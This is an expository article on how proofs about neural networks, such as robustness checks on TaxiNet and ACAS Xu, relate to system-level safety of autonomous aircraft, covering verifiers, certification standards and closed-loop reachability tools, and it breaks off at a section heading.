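# Relating neural-network properties to system-level safety in autonomous systems

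## Networks, control loops and the two kinds of property

Self-driving cars, pilotless aircraft and other autonomous vehicles increasingly rely on neural networks to interpret camera images or choose manoeuvres. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of parameters, which are adjusted during training so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Before an autonomous vehicle enters service, its maker has to convince a certification authority that the vehicle as a whole is acceptably safe. But most of what engineers can prove or measure about a network concerns only which outputs follow from which inputs. A proof of this kind does not cover the vehicle's surroundings, such as the runway or other traffic. Safety engineers therefore have to relate properties of the network to properties of the moving vehicle.

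### The closed loop

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a camera-guided aircraft as a loop of four components: a camera, a perception network, a controller and the dynamics. The state, s, is the short list of numbers that matter for the task. For an aircraft on a taxiway, these are its sideways distance from the centre line (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and that line (the heading error). The camera takes an image from the aircraft's current position, and the perception network uses it to estimate the state, s_est. The controller converts the estimate into a steering command, and the dynamics, meaning the physics of the aircraft on the ground, determine the next state, s′, from s and the command. The camera then takes its next image from s′. This makes the system a closed loop, in which each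 output of the network affects its later inputs.

With a perfect network, s_est would equal s at every step. Real networks make errors, partly because one state can produce many different images. The same position looks different at noon and in rain, so Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the camera as a map from a state to a probability distribution over images.

A small model shows how an error travels round the loop. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, write the motion of a taxiing aircraft with cross-track position p, heading error θ and steering angle φ as

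p′ = p + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the taxi speed (5 metres per second), L the distance between front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt the time step. The controller sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, using the network's estimates of p and θ because it has no access to the true values. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres off the line on the positive side and pointing straight ahead. Correct estimates give φ = −2.22, and the aircraft turns back towards the line. If the network puts the aircraft 3 metres off on the other side, φ comes out as +2.22 and the aircraft turns further away. One such error does little harm if the next estimate is right. But the next image comes from a slightly worse position, and a run of similar errors can take the aircraft off the pavement.

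Networks play two roles in these loops. A perception network, like the one just described, estimates the state from images or other rich sensor data. A controller network takes a state estimate of a few numbers and outputs a command. Their inputs differ greatly in size. Katz and colleagues note that a taxiing controller working from the state needs two input numbers, while even their very small image-based version needs 128, one per pixel. An engineer can write down the range of each of the two numbers, but nobody has a comparable description of all the pixel arrays that look like a runway.

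Some designs combine the network and the controller. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a taxiing network whose final layer is linear. The steering rule is also linear, so the two merge into a single network that maps images to rudder commands.

### TaxiNet, a perception network

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. A forward-facing camera on the right wing sends images to a network that estimates cross-track and heading error, and a handwritten controller uses those estimates to steer the aircraft (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). The name now usually refers to the network alone. The version that Păsăreanu's group analysed has 24 layers and takes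 colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, so it maps 216,000 input numbers to two outputs.

Boeing gave that group two safety requirements. The aircraft must never leave the taxiway, which means its cross-track error must stay within 8 metres on either side. It must also never turn more than 35 degrees from the centre line, because recovering from such an angle would be difficult.

Researchers have often used the taxiing problem, but with different safety limits and networks. Fremont and colleagues worked to a stricter Boeing requirement of 1.5 metres from the centre line, whereas *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) counts a position as a failure only at 10 metres or more. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) concerns a network with roughly 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The small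 network from the stress-testing study has three hidden layers with 32 units in all and takes 8-by-16-pixel images. A safety proof for the small network with a 10-metre limit therefore does not apply to Boeing's network with an 8-metre limit.

Automatic taxiing remains a standard benchmark, for instance in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). Industry is also pursuing it. Boeing (2025) reported on tests of new taxiing technology, including a function to steer an airplane from gate to runway while the pilots constantly monitor it.

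### ACAS Xu, a controller network

ACAS Xu is the drone variant of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. It takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles describing the geometry, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then selects one of five horizontal advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

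The original design uses a lookup table instead of a network. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that an optimisation method called dynamic programming scores every advisory in millions of situations, and the aircraft then looks up the scores. The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out reduced it to 120 million situations and just over 2 gigabytes, but older certified flight computers had room only for something under 120 megabytes. Julian and his co-authors trained a network to reproduce the scores, and it needed only 2.4 megabytes. Most later researchers have studied a version that splits the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time-to-separation band.

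The compression is more faithful for some advice than for others. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the certified tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of the situations where the right advice was to do nothing, but in only 57 to 70% of those that called for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94% agreement on turns for a network of their own. The tables seem to have changed between the two studies, which may explain part of the difference. Boniol's five hold about 90 million situations each, far more in total than the 120 million in the earlier work.

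### Network properties

A network property has the form "for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y." Researchers often write instead that f(x) never falls in a forbidden set. Both forms describe a single pass through the network. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses "verification" to mean determining whether such a property holds with a provable guarantee, which testing on any number of sample inputs does not give.

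Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several such properties of the ACAS Xu networks in *Reluplex*. (This is Guy Katz; the taxiing study is by Sydney Katz.) One property concerns encounters in which the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. X is then a box of distances, angles and speeds, and the property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" for any input in X.

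The most widely studied network property is local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, label(x′) = label(x).

‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single input number, so the condition means that no combination of changes up to δ alters the answer. For example, suppose a toy network outputs "left" when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive and "right" otherwise. At x = (0.5, 0.4), 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.6 and the answer is "left". Changing both inputs by at most δ can lower this value by at most 3δ, so the network is robust at this point for every δ below 0.2.

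Real networks need a solver to do this arithmetic. Reluplex checked an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary input points. At one point, it found an input within δ = 0.05 that changes the network's answer and proved that no such input exists within 0.025. At another, it proved that none exists within 0.1, the largest value tried. TaxiNet outputs distances and angles instead of labels, so the natural version of the definition requires its output to change by no more than some small ε. Neither version refers to the correct answer.

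### System-level safety properties

A system-level safety property concerns the states that the whole loop passes through over time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) defines it using two sets of states: I, where the system may start, and E, the erroneous states that could mean catastrophe. The system is safe if R, the set of all states it can reach from I within the period of interest, has no state in common with E.

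For ACAS Xu, they take E to be every state with the intruder within 500 feet. Their I contains encounters that begin when the intruder comes into sensor range, at 8,000 feet, with both speeds fixed and both aircraft at the same altitude. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, use the same 500 feet but start from beyond 60,760 feet, allow a wide range of speeds and include encounters with a changing vertical separation. Both studies test whether the system prevents collisions, but showing that it does for the first I would leave the question open for most of the second, so a certifier has to examine I as closely as E.

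Other requirements include timing in the property itself. For test runs that began well off the centre line, Fremont and colleagues required TaxiNet to bring the aircraft to within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and keep it there for the rest of the run.

The property can also be probabilistic, with a limit on the chance of ever entering E. Păsăreanu and colleagues, in their TaxiNet case study, calculate the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway and, separately, the probability that it eventually turns too far. Such a probability needs a stated duration or number of steps, because a longer run gives more chances to fail. Aviation requirements therefore specify rates, such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

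Bak and Tran use the head-on property from Reluplex to distinguish network properties from system-level safety properties. Proving that the network always commands a turn does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds to the command and whether the system changes its advice a few seconds later.

### How requirements normally pass from aircraft to component

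Conventional certification connects the parts to the whole from the top down. Under the aviation standard ARP4754A, as Clavière and colleagues describe it, engineers start with safety requirements on the aircraft, refine them into requirements on each system, and refine those again until every item, a single piece of hardware or software, has a correct and comprehensive specification. A second standard, DO-178C, then prescribes the checks that show a software item behaves exactly as specified. If each refinement is sound and each item meets its specification, the aircraft meets its requirements. For taxiing, engineers might refine "stay on the taxiway" into a limit on steering error, and then refine that into a limit on error in the position estimate.

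Clavière's group finds that this chain breaks at the network in two places, the first of which is the specification. For a network, a developer has a set of examples, which fix the desired output only at the points they cover. In TaxiNet's case, an engineer cannot check the apparent item requirement "estimate the position to within a metre on every taxiway image" until somebody defines "every taxiway image" as a set of pixel values.

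The other break comes after the specification, because training does not guarantee that the finished network meets even a complete one. ACAS Xu is the better example here because its table comes close to a full specification, with the system using the nearest entry for situations between the listed ones. The networks still depart from the table, but not every departure makes the aircraft less safe. Julian and colleagues simulated millions of encounters and found that their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation, which they attribute to the network smoothing over the table's coarse steps. A mismatch between a network and its specification therefore does not show whether the aircraft is safe.

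One response is to look for requirements that make sense for a network in isolation. Huang and colleagues call robustness to small input changes an important low-level requirement for certification, and an engineer can state it without knowing anything about the vehicle. But in the conventional chain of requirements, engineers justify a low-level requirement by deriving it from a higher-level one, and they usually specify local robustness without doing so.

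Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) write in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that existing proofs about networks are partial, because the tools handle only networks of modest size and the results do not cover the whole input space. They add that it was "unknown how to relate" such partial results to a strong guarantee that the whole vehicle is safe. For TaxiNet, a proof of local robustness at every one of the 11,108 images in Boeing's test set would cover 11,108 small neighbourhoods in a space of 216,000 dimensions. Further work would be needed to show from this that the aircraft stays within the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees.

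## What proofs about the network alone establish

A verifier is a program that proves properties of a network. Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an input x in X whose output f(x) falls outside Y. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds.

### How a verifier works

Most of these networks consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z), a function called ReLU. Each neuron is either active, when it outputs z unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. For any one combination of these states, the network is a linear function, and a linear-programming solver can decide whether a counterexample exists. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

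A verifier can instead hand all the combinations to a constraint solver at once. Suppose z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The verifier describes the neuron's output y using a switch d that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. The verifier writes these constraints for every neuron, adds "x is in X" and "f(x) is not in Y", and has the solver search for values that satisfy them all. If no such values exist, the property holds. The solver still splits the problem into cases, but it can often discard many at once.

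Bound propagation takes less computation. The verifier starts from the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. These ranges always contain the true values but can be too wide. For example, a toy network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output a + b. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, and simple propagation does not account for the fact that a and b are never positive together, so it gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. Splitting on whether a is active gives a tighter bound. The output is at most 1 in both cases, because b is zero when a is active and a is zero when it is inactive.

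The best current verifiers bound each neuron with linear functions of the inputs and split cases only where those bounds are too loose. Linear bounds preserve more of the dependence between neurons than fixed ranges do.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Reluplex took between seconds and days to check properties from a set of ten for the ACAS Xu networks, and some checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that now uses the same ten properties as a routine benchmark. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. Three verifiers completed all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 46.

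The property holds in 139 of the checks and fails in 47. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) credits Reluplex with proving the ten properties, but a certifier should not assume that every ACAS Xu network satisfies them.

The field has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. Its results on five benchmarks show what is within reach:

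| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Property | Holds | Fails | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Robustness, monotonicity, output ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifier (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | Same label under tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
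| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label when one or more pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size alone no longer prevents a network from being verified. VGG16 takes nearly as many input values as TaxiNet, although some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are far smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and more than a third of their checks remained unresolved.

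The size of the neighbourhood matters at least as much. Ladner's group includes six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One of them labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the correct label survives any change of up to 2/255 per pixel for 66.0%. For a version trained for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proven share to 35.5%.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. A lower-ranked tool reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a wrong answer of "holds" would probably go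 unnoticed. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs along with the answers. Until then, a certifier who uses a verifier's result has to trust that the verifier is correct.

### Two Boeing networks

In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied the Venus verifier, which uses the constraint encoding above, to two systems that Boeing had developed for the same DARPA project as TaxiNet (*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*).

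The first is an image classifier for obstacles. It labels an image "vehicle" or "person", or reports a novel object if it is not confident of either. The network has about 100,000 neurons and takes images of 255 by 255 pixels in three colours. The group picked 20 images that the network classified correctly and gave Venus two hours for each check:

| Largest change per pixel value | Robust | Not robust | Timed out |
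|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, the only radius with a clean result is about a fortieth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. At a radius of 0.01, or two to three steps, Venus found a change that makes the network classify a vehicle as a novel object. The faster 2026 verifiers would probably settle more of these checks, but the ten failures at 0.01 would remain.

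The other system decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing at an airport without a control tower. Its network takes eight numbers (the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle) and estimates the probability of a collision. The aircraft abandons the landing if the estimate exceeds 0.75. Venus answered every query in under a second. For 50 simulated encounters without a collision, the decision was robust at every radius up to 1.5. For 50 that ended in a collision, it was robust in 48 at a radius of 0.5 and in 45 at 1.5.

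### Errors that matter together

Both Boeing analyses test whether a decision stays the same. Many perception networks instead output positions, for which some error is acceptable, and how much depends on how the rest of the system uses them. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, study a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked airplane, such as points on its wings and tail. A separate algorithm uses all 23 to calculate the airplane's position and orientation relative to the camera.

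Earlier methods gave each keypoint its own error limit, which can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a calculation uses only the horizontal distance between two keypoints and tolerates an error of 4 pixels in it. If e₁ and e₂ are the keypoints' horizontal errors, the requirement is |e₁ − e₂| ≤ 4. Separate symmetric limits must allow for errors in opposite directions, so each keypoint can be off by at most 2 pixels. A network that shifts both keypoints 5 pixels to the right would exceed these limits, even though the distance between them is exactly correct.

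Luo and Liu derive a joint limit on all the keypoint errors from a tolerance on the final pose, which is 10 degrees of rotation about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres of position. Their verifier computes a set that contains every output the network could produce, then searches it for keypoints that break the joint limit. For pasted-in people and vehicles that do not overlap the airplane, it verified 98 to 100% of cases at half this tolerance, where the separate method verified none. At a tenth of the tolerance, it verified only 5 to 10%, although random testing found no violation in about 90%. The computed set is evidently much larger than the set of outputs that occur in practice.

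The disturbances are still limited. Brightness changes by only one or two levels out of 255. For the pasted objects, X contains the original image, up to four altered versions and all blends of them, so it includes a half-transparent person at one chosen spot but not a solid person two metres to the left. The step from pose tolerance to keypoint limits also uses a linear approximation, so the proof is exact for the keypoints but only approximate for the pose. Still, the requirement can be traced to a pose tolerance, whereas an arbitrary robustness radius has no such justification.

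### What is missing between the proof and the vehicle

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, offer a useful way to set out the gap. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which holds for a model m and the data D that engineers used to build it, from an operational guarantee G, which holds for a real system w in a real environment e. An assumption A connects the two:

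Ĝ(m, D) and A(w, e, m, D) together imply G(w, e).

A proof about a model applies to the real system only under further assumptions, such as that inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the training data. One study collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and monitoring in systems that combine software with physical machinery. Only 8.5% of the labels assigned to these assumptions concerned sensing and perception, while 54% concerned modelling. Some conditions on perception may be hidden inside the models, but a reader who wants to know when a guarantee applies will often not find them stated.

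The most obvious assumption that a network proof leaves unproven is that the inputs met in use belong to X. Suppose a camera has a single pixel with 256 brightness levels. Proofs around ten images, each covering two levels up and down, cover at most 50 of the 256 possible inputs, or about 20%. With two pixels, ten such neighbourhoods cover at most 250 of 65,536 inputs, or 0.4%, and the share shrinks with every further pixel. Most combinations never occur in practice, but this does not help without a list of those that do. Coverage is easier to check for ACAS Xu, because its properties cover whole boxes of encounters and an engineer can check whether a real encounter lies inside the box.

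Making the neighbourhoods larger does not help much, because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how conditions differ. Suppose a white taxiway line has brightness 200 and the tarmac beside it 100. Light fog that raises the tarmac to 140 changes those pixels by 40, far more than the radii in most proofs allow. But a neighbourhood with a radius of 50 also contains an image in which the line and tarmac are both 150, so the line is invisible. No network could estimate the aircraft's position from that image, so a proof that covered the fog this way would require the network to do something impossible.

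Turning the camera causes a similar problem, since moving the line by one pixel changes the values at its edges by 100. The MetaRoom benchmark starts from real camera movements and computes the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. According to Ladner and colleagues, these movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in two millionths of a second.

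Local robustness does not refer to the correct answer, so a network that reports the wrong side of the centre line for every image in a neighbourhood is still robust there. Kouvaros and colleagues avoided this problem by checking only images that the classifier got right. But the classifier's overall error rate was 30%, and in operation there are no labels to show which images it has classified correctly.

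Even a correct bound on the error at every step leaves open what happens when the errors feed back into the system. In the taxiing model with the steering rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with angles in degrees, suppose the network always overestimates the heading error by 5 degrees and is otherwise perfect. The aircraft settles where it points straight ahead and the rule commands no steering, so

0 = −0.74p − 0.44 × 5, which gives p ≈ −3.

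A network that is never wrong by more than 5 degrees thus holds the aircraft about 3 metres off the centre line. This satisfies the 8-metre limit but violates the 1.5-metre one, so the network property alone does not establish whether the system is safe. The same is true of controller networks. Bak and Tran found collisions when ACAS Xu networks were run in the closed loop, although most property checks on those networks succeed.

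A failed check, however, need not mean danger. If the aircraft is 3 metres off and the network reports 4, the estimate breaks a half-metre error limit, but the aircraft still steers the right way. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that, in the landing system, a large enough neighbourhood around a collision may include encounters in which the other vehicle is slower and the two would miss each other, so that continuing the landing is the right decision. The five failures at a radius of 1.5 could then be dangerous errors, sensible decisions or a mixture, and the robustness check does not distinguish between these cases. Writing a specification that tolerates harmless errors requires information about the rest of the system.

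### The case for network proofs as component evidence

A local robustness proof can rule out one kind of failure. If an engineer knows that sensor noise changes each pixel by at most one level, a proof for two levels shows that noise alone cannot change the network's answer on the images checked. Random testing cannot show this, because harmful combinations of pixel changes may be extremely rare. When the proof fails, a complete verifier such as Venus can produce a counterexample, which developers can examine and add to the training data.

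The case is much stronger when a network takes only a few numbers as input and has a complete specification. Christensen and colleagues study the Safety Net design for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They use the original lookup table as the specification and run the trained networks on every entry, about 2.2 million for turns and 36 million for climbs and descents. Wherever a network gives the wrong advisory, they store the right one in a small table that overrides the network. The combined system therefore agrees with the full table at every listed point. In the best designs, the networks alone give the right advisory for at least 97% of the entries, and the system for turns shrinks by a factor of almost 1,000.

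This exhaustive testing covers only the listed points, and most real encounters fall between them. Christensen's group describes an earlier Safety Net that used verifiers to cover the space between those points. Its developers divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes, keeping both speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation fixed. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. If the proof failed, they stored the table's own entry for that box.

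Here a network proof meets the conventional certification requirements for component evidence. The requirement "agree with the table" comes from the system's design, the proof covers every input in the box, and an engineer can tell which box an encounter belongs to. A certifier could therefore apply existing safety evidence for the table to the network within those boxes. However, the design also overrides any departures from the table that would have improved on it, and Julian and colleagues' simulations suggest that some would. The argument also depends on the table being safe, which engineers can establish only by following encounters over time.

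## Proofs about the whole loop when the network reads a few numbers

Reachability analysis starts with a set containing every permitted starting state of a system and computes a reachable set for each later moment. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the modelled system is safe throughout the period analysed. A simulation covers only one starting state, so even millions of simulations can miss a dangerous one. Reachability analysis suits controller networks because they take only a few numbers as input.

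### One step at a time

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation that most tools share. At each control step, the tool first bounds the commands that the network could give for any state in the current set. Bound propagation can do this because it involves only the network. The tool then uses the vehicle's dynamics to compute a new set that contains every state the vehicle could reach from the current set under any of those commands. The next step starts from this new set.

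When the dynamics are nonlinear, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system reaches a given state. The tools therefore compute sets that contain every reachable state and some unreachable ones, which can make a safe system look unsafe but not the reverse.

A one-number system shows how the sets become too large. Let the state x lie between 1 and 2, let the controller give the command u = −0.5x, and let the next state be x + u. The commands then lie between −1 and −0.5. A tool that treats x and u as independent adds the two ranges and gets [0, 1.5]. But the command −1 occurs only when x is 2, and −0.5 only when x is 1. The next state is really 0.5x, so the true set is [0.5, 1]. Repeating the calculation makes the gap wider:

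| Step | True set | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

The true set halves in width at every step, while the computed set becomes 50% wider. After ten steps, the true set is about 0.001 wide and the computed set about 58. If states below −1 are unsafe, the analysis fails to prove safety at the third step, although the real system never goes below zero.

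One remedy is to split the starting set and analyse the pieces separately. In this example, halving the starting set delays the problem by fewer than two steps, because 1.5² is more than 2. Splitting also takes much more computation when the state has more dimensions. Halving the range of each of four state variables produces 16 pieces, and halving each range again produces 256.

### Keeping the command tied to the state

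A better remedy is to carry a formula from step to step. The tool writes the state as x = 1.5 + 0.5a, where a can be anything from −1 to 1. The command is then −0.75 − 0.25a, and the next state is 0.75 + 0.25a, which has a range of exactly [0.5, 1]. Because the same a appears in both the state and the command, the tool does not combine states and commands that cannot occur together.

The star sets in the tool NNV are formulas of this kind, with linear constraints on variables such as a. According to *NNV* (2020), the tool can compute the exact reachable set when the dynamics are linear and the network uses ReLU neurons. The exact calculation must split a set wherever a neuron could be either active or inactive, and Bak and Tran note that it requires a lot of computation for large starting sets. For nonlinear dynamics, NNV analyses the network with star sets and the vehicle with a different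 kind of set, and the result is an over-approximation. The current version also has a statistical method that works better on large networks, but Ladner and colleagues point out that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

Verisig instead turns the network into part of the dynamics. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, consider networks whose neurons use the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth alternative to ReLU. For a fixed input z, let g(t) = σ(tz). This function starts at 0.5 when t = 0, reaches σ(z) when t = 1, and in between satisfies

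dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g).

The equation has the same form as an equation of motion, with t as an artificial time. Each neuron thus becomes another variable that changes over time, so an existing tool for analysing dynamics can handle the network and the vehicle together.

Following every neuron through this artificial time is slow, so the later version of Verisig uses Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, wide enough to cover the polynomial's error. In four case studies, the change improved scalability by an order of magnitude without losing precision. When Ivanov's group tuned Verisig and NNV to take roughly the same time on a cruise-control problem, Verisig's reachable sets were significantly smaller. The group suspects that NNV loses precision because it analyses the network and the vehicle in turn.

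ReLU has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative and therefore no Taylor series. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, solved this with Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For inputs from −1 to 1, the simplest Bernstein polynomial for ReLU is the straight line 0.5z + 0.5. The line never falls below ReLU, and the gap is largest at zero, where it is 0.5. POLAR-Express, the improved version of the tool, lowers the line by half that gap and gets

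ReLU(z) = 0.5z + 0.25, give or take 0.25.

Remainders can accumulate too. Suppose the controller in the one-number system is a network whose Taylor model is −0.5x, give or take 0.05. After one step the state is 0.5x₀ + e₁, where x₀ is the starting state and e₁ is an error of at most 0.05. The next command depends on that state, so it also contains e₁. If the tool keeps e₁ as a symbol, the two appearances partly cancel and leave 0.5e₁, so the total error bound never exceeds 0.1. If it replaces each appearance with an interval, they add up to as much as 1.5 times the original error, and the bound grows without limit as the steps continue. POLAR keeps remainders symbolic in this way as they pass from one layer of the network to the next.

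NNV mostly carries a range of states from step to step, whereas Verisig and POLAR-Express carry an approximate function from the starting state to the current one. Wang and colleagues find that the functions often work for larger starting sets and longer periods, but the polynomials that make them precise take a lot of computation.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

An annual competition called ARCH-COMP tests such tools on complete loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. NNV, Verisig and POLAR-Express did not take part, but the entrants use related techniques. CROWN-Reach, for example, joins the linear bounds of the network verifier α,β-CROWN to Taylor models of the vehicle. Five benchmarks show the range of results for three of the tools:

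| Requirement | Period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Small drone climbs to a set height and holds it | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Undecided |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | 1 s | Undecided | Proved in 67 s | Proved in 14 min |
| Simple airplane model stays within limits | 2 s | Violated | Violated | Violated |
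| Docking spacecraft obeys a speed limit | 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The networks are far smaller than those verifiers can now handle in isolation. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become faster.

A tool can return an undecided result for a safe controller because the sets it computes are too loose. In the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs look stable while its computed set explodes in size. The drone also behaves correctly in simulations, but JuliaReach could prove this only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

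Training can make a controller easier to verify. One benchmark has two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained conventionally on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that the conventionally trained network was safe, and 2 seconds for the network trained on sets.

The verdict can also depend on details outside the network. Three tools proved that a network swings a single pendulum into the required range on time, using a model in which the network gives a new command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that adjusts its command continuously, and under that assumption the same network misses the deadline.

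A benchmark based on VerticalCAS, an experimental relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, shows the same dependence on the pilot. It requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds. The encounters begin with a vertical gap of about 130 feet and differ in the aircraft's initial climb rate. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both found a violation for a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. This violation is not yet a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally. A proof about VerticalCAS therefore has to include a model of the pilot.

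### ACAS Xu, forwards from first detection

The ACAS Xu networks are harder to analyse in a loop than most of these benchmarks because a small difference in position can change the advisory, and therefore which network runs next.

Clavière and colleagues track each box of states together with the current turn command. At every one-second step, they use one tool to bound the aircraft's motion and another to find which commands the current network could give anywhere in the box. If there are three possible commands, they split the box into three, each with a different command. Repeated splitting would soon make the calculation unmanageable, so they merge the closest boxes that share a command until at most five remain. A merged box also covers the gap between the original two, which makes the bounds somewhat less precise.

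Their encounters begin with the intruder anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the aircraft. A single box around this circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft have already collided. They therefore divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 problems. When the analysis failed for one of these, they split it into eight smaller problems and tried again, up to twice.

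After about 12 days of computing, they had proved that the networks prevent a collision from 90.3% of the starting states. The other 9.7% are undecided. Coverage fell to about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right and was between 85% and 100% elsewhere. These figures are shares of the starting set and don't account for how often each kind of encounter happens. If intruders mostly approached from the front left, the proof would cover fewer than 90.3% of real encounters.

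The result holds for one pair of speeds, 700 feet per second for the aircraft and 600 for the intruder, with both at the same altitude. Within those limits, a certifier could rely on it for the starting states the proof covers. For the other starting states, Clavière's group suggest switching to a more robust controller.

### ACAS Xu, backwards from a collision

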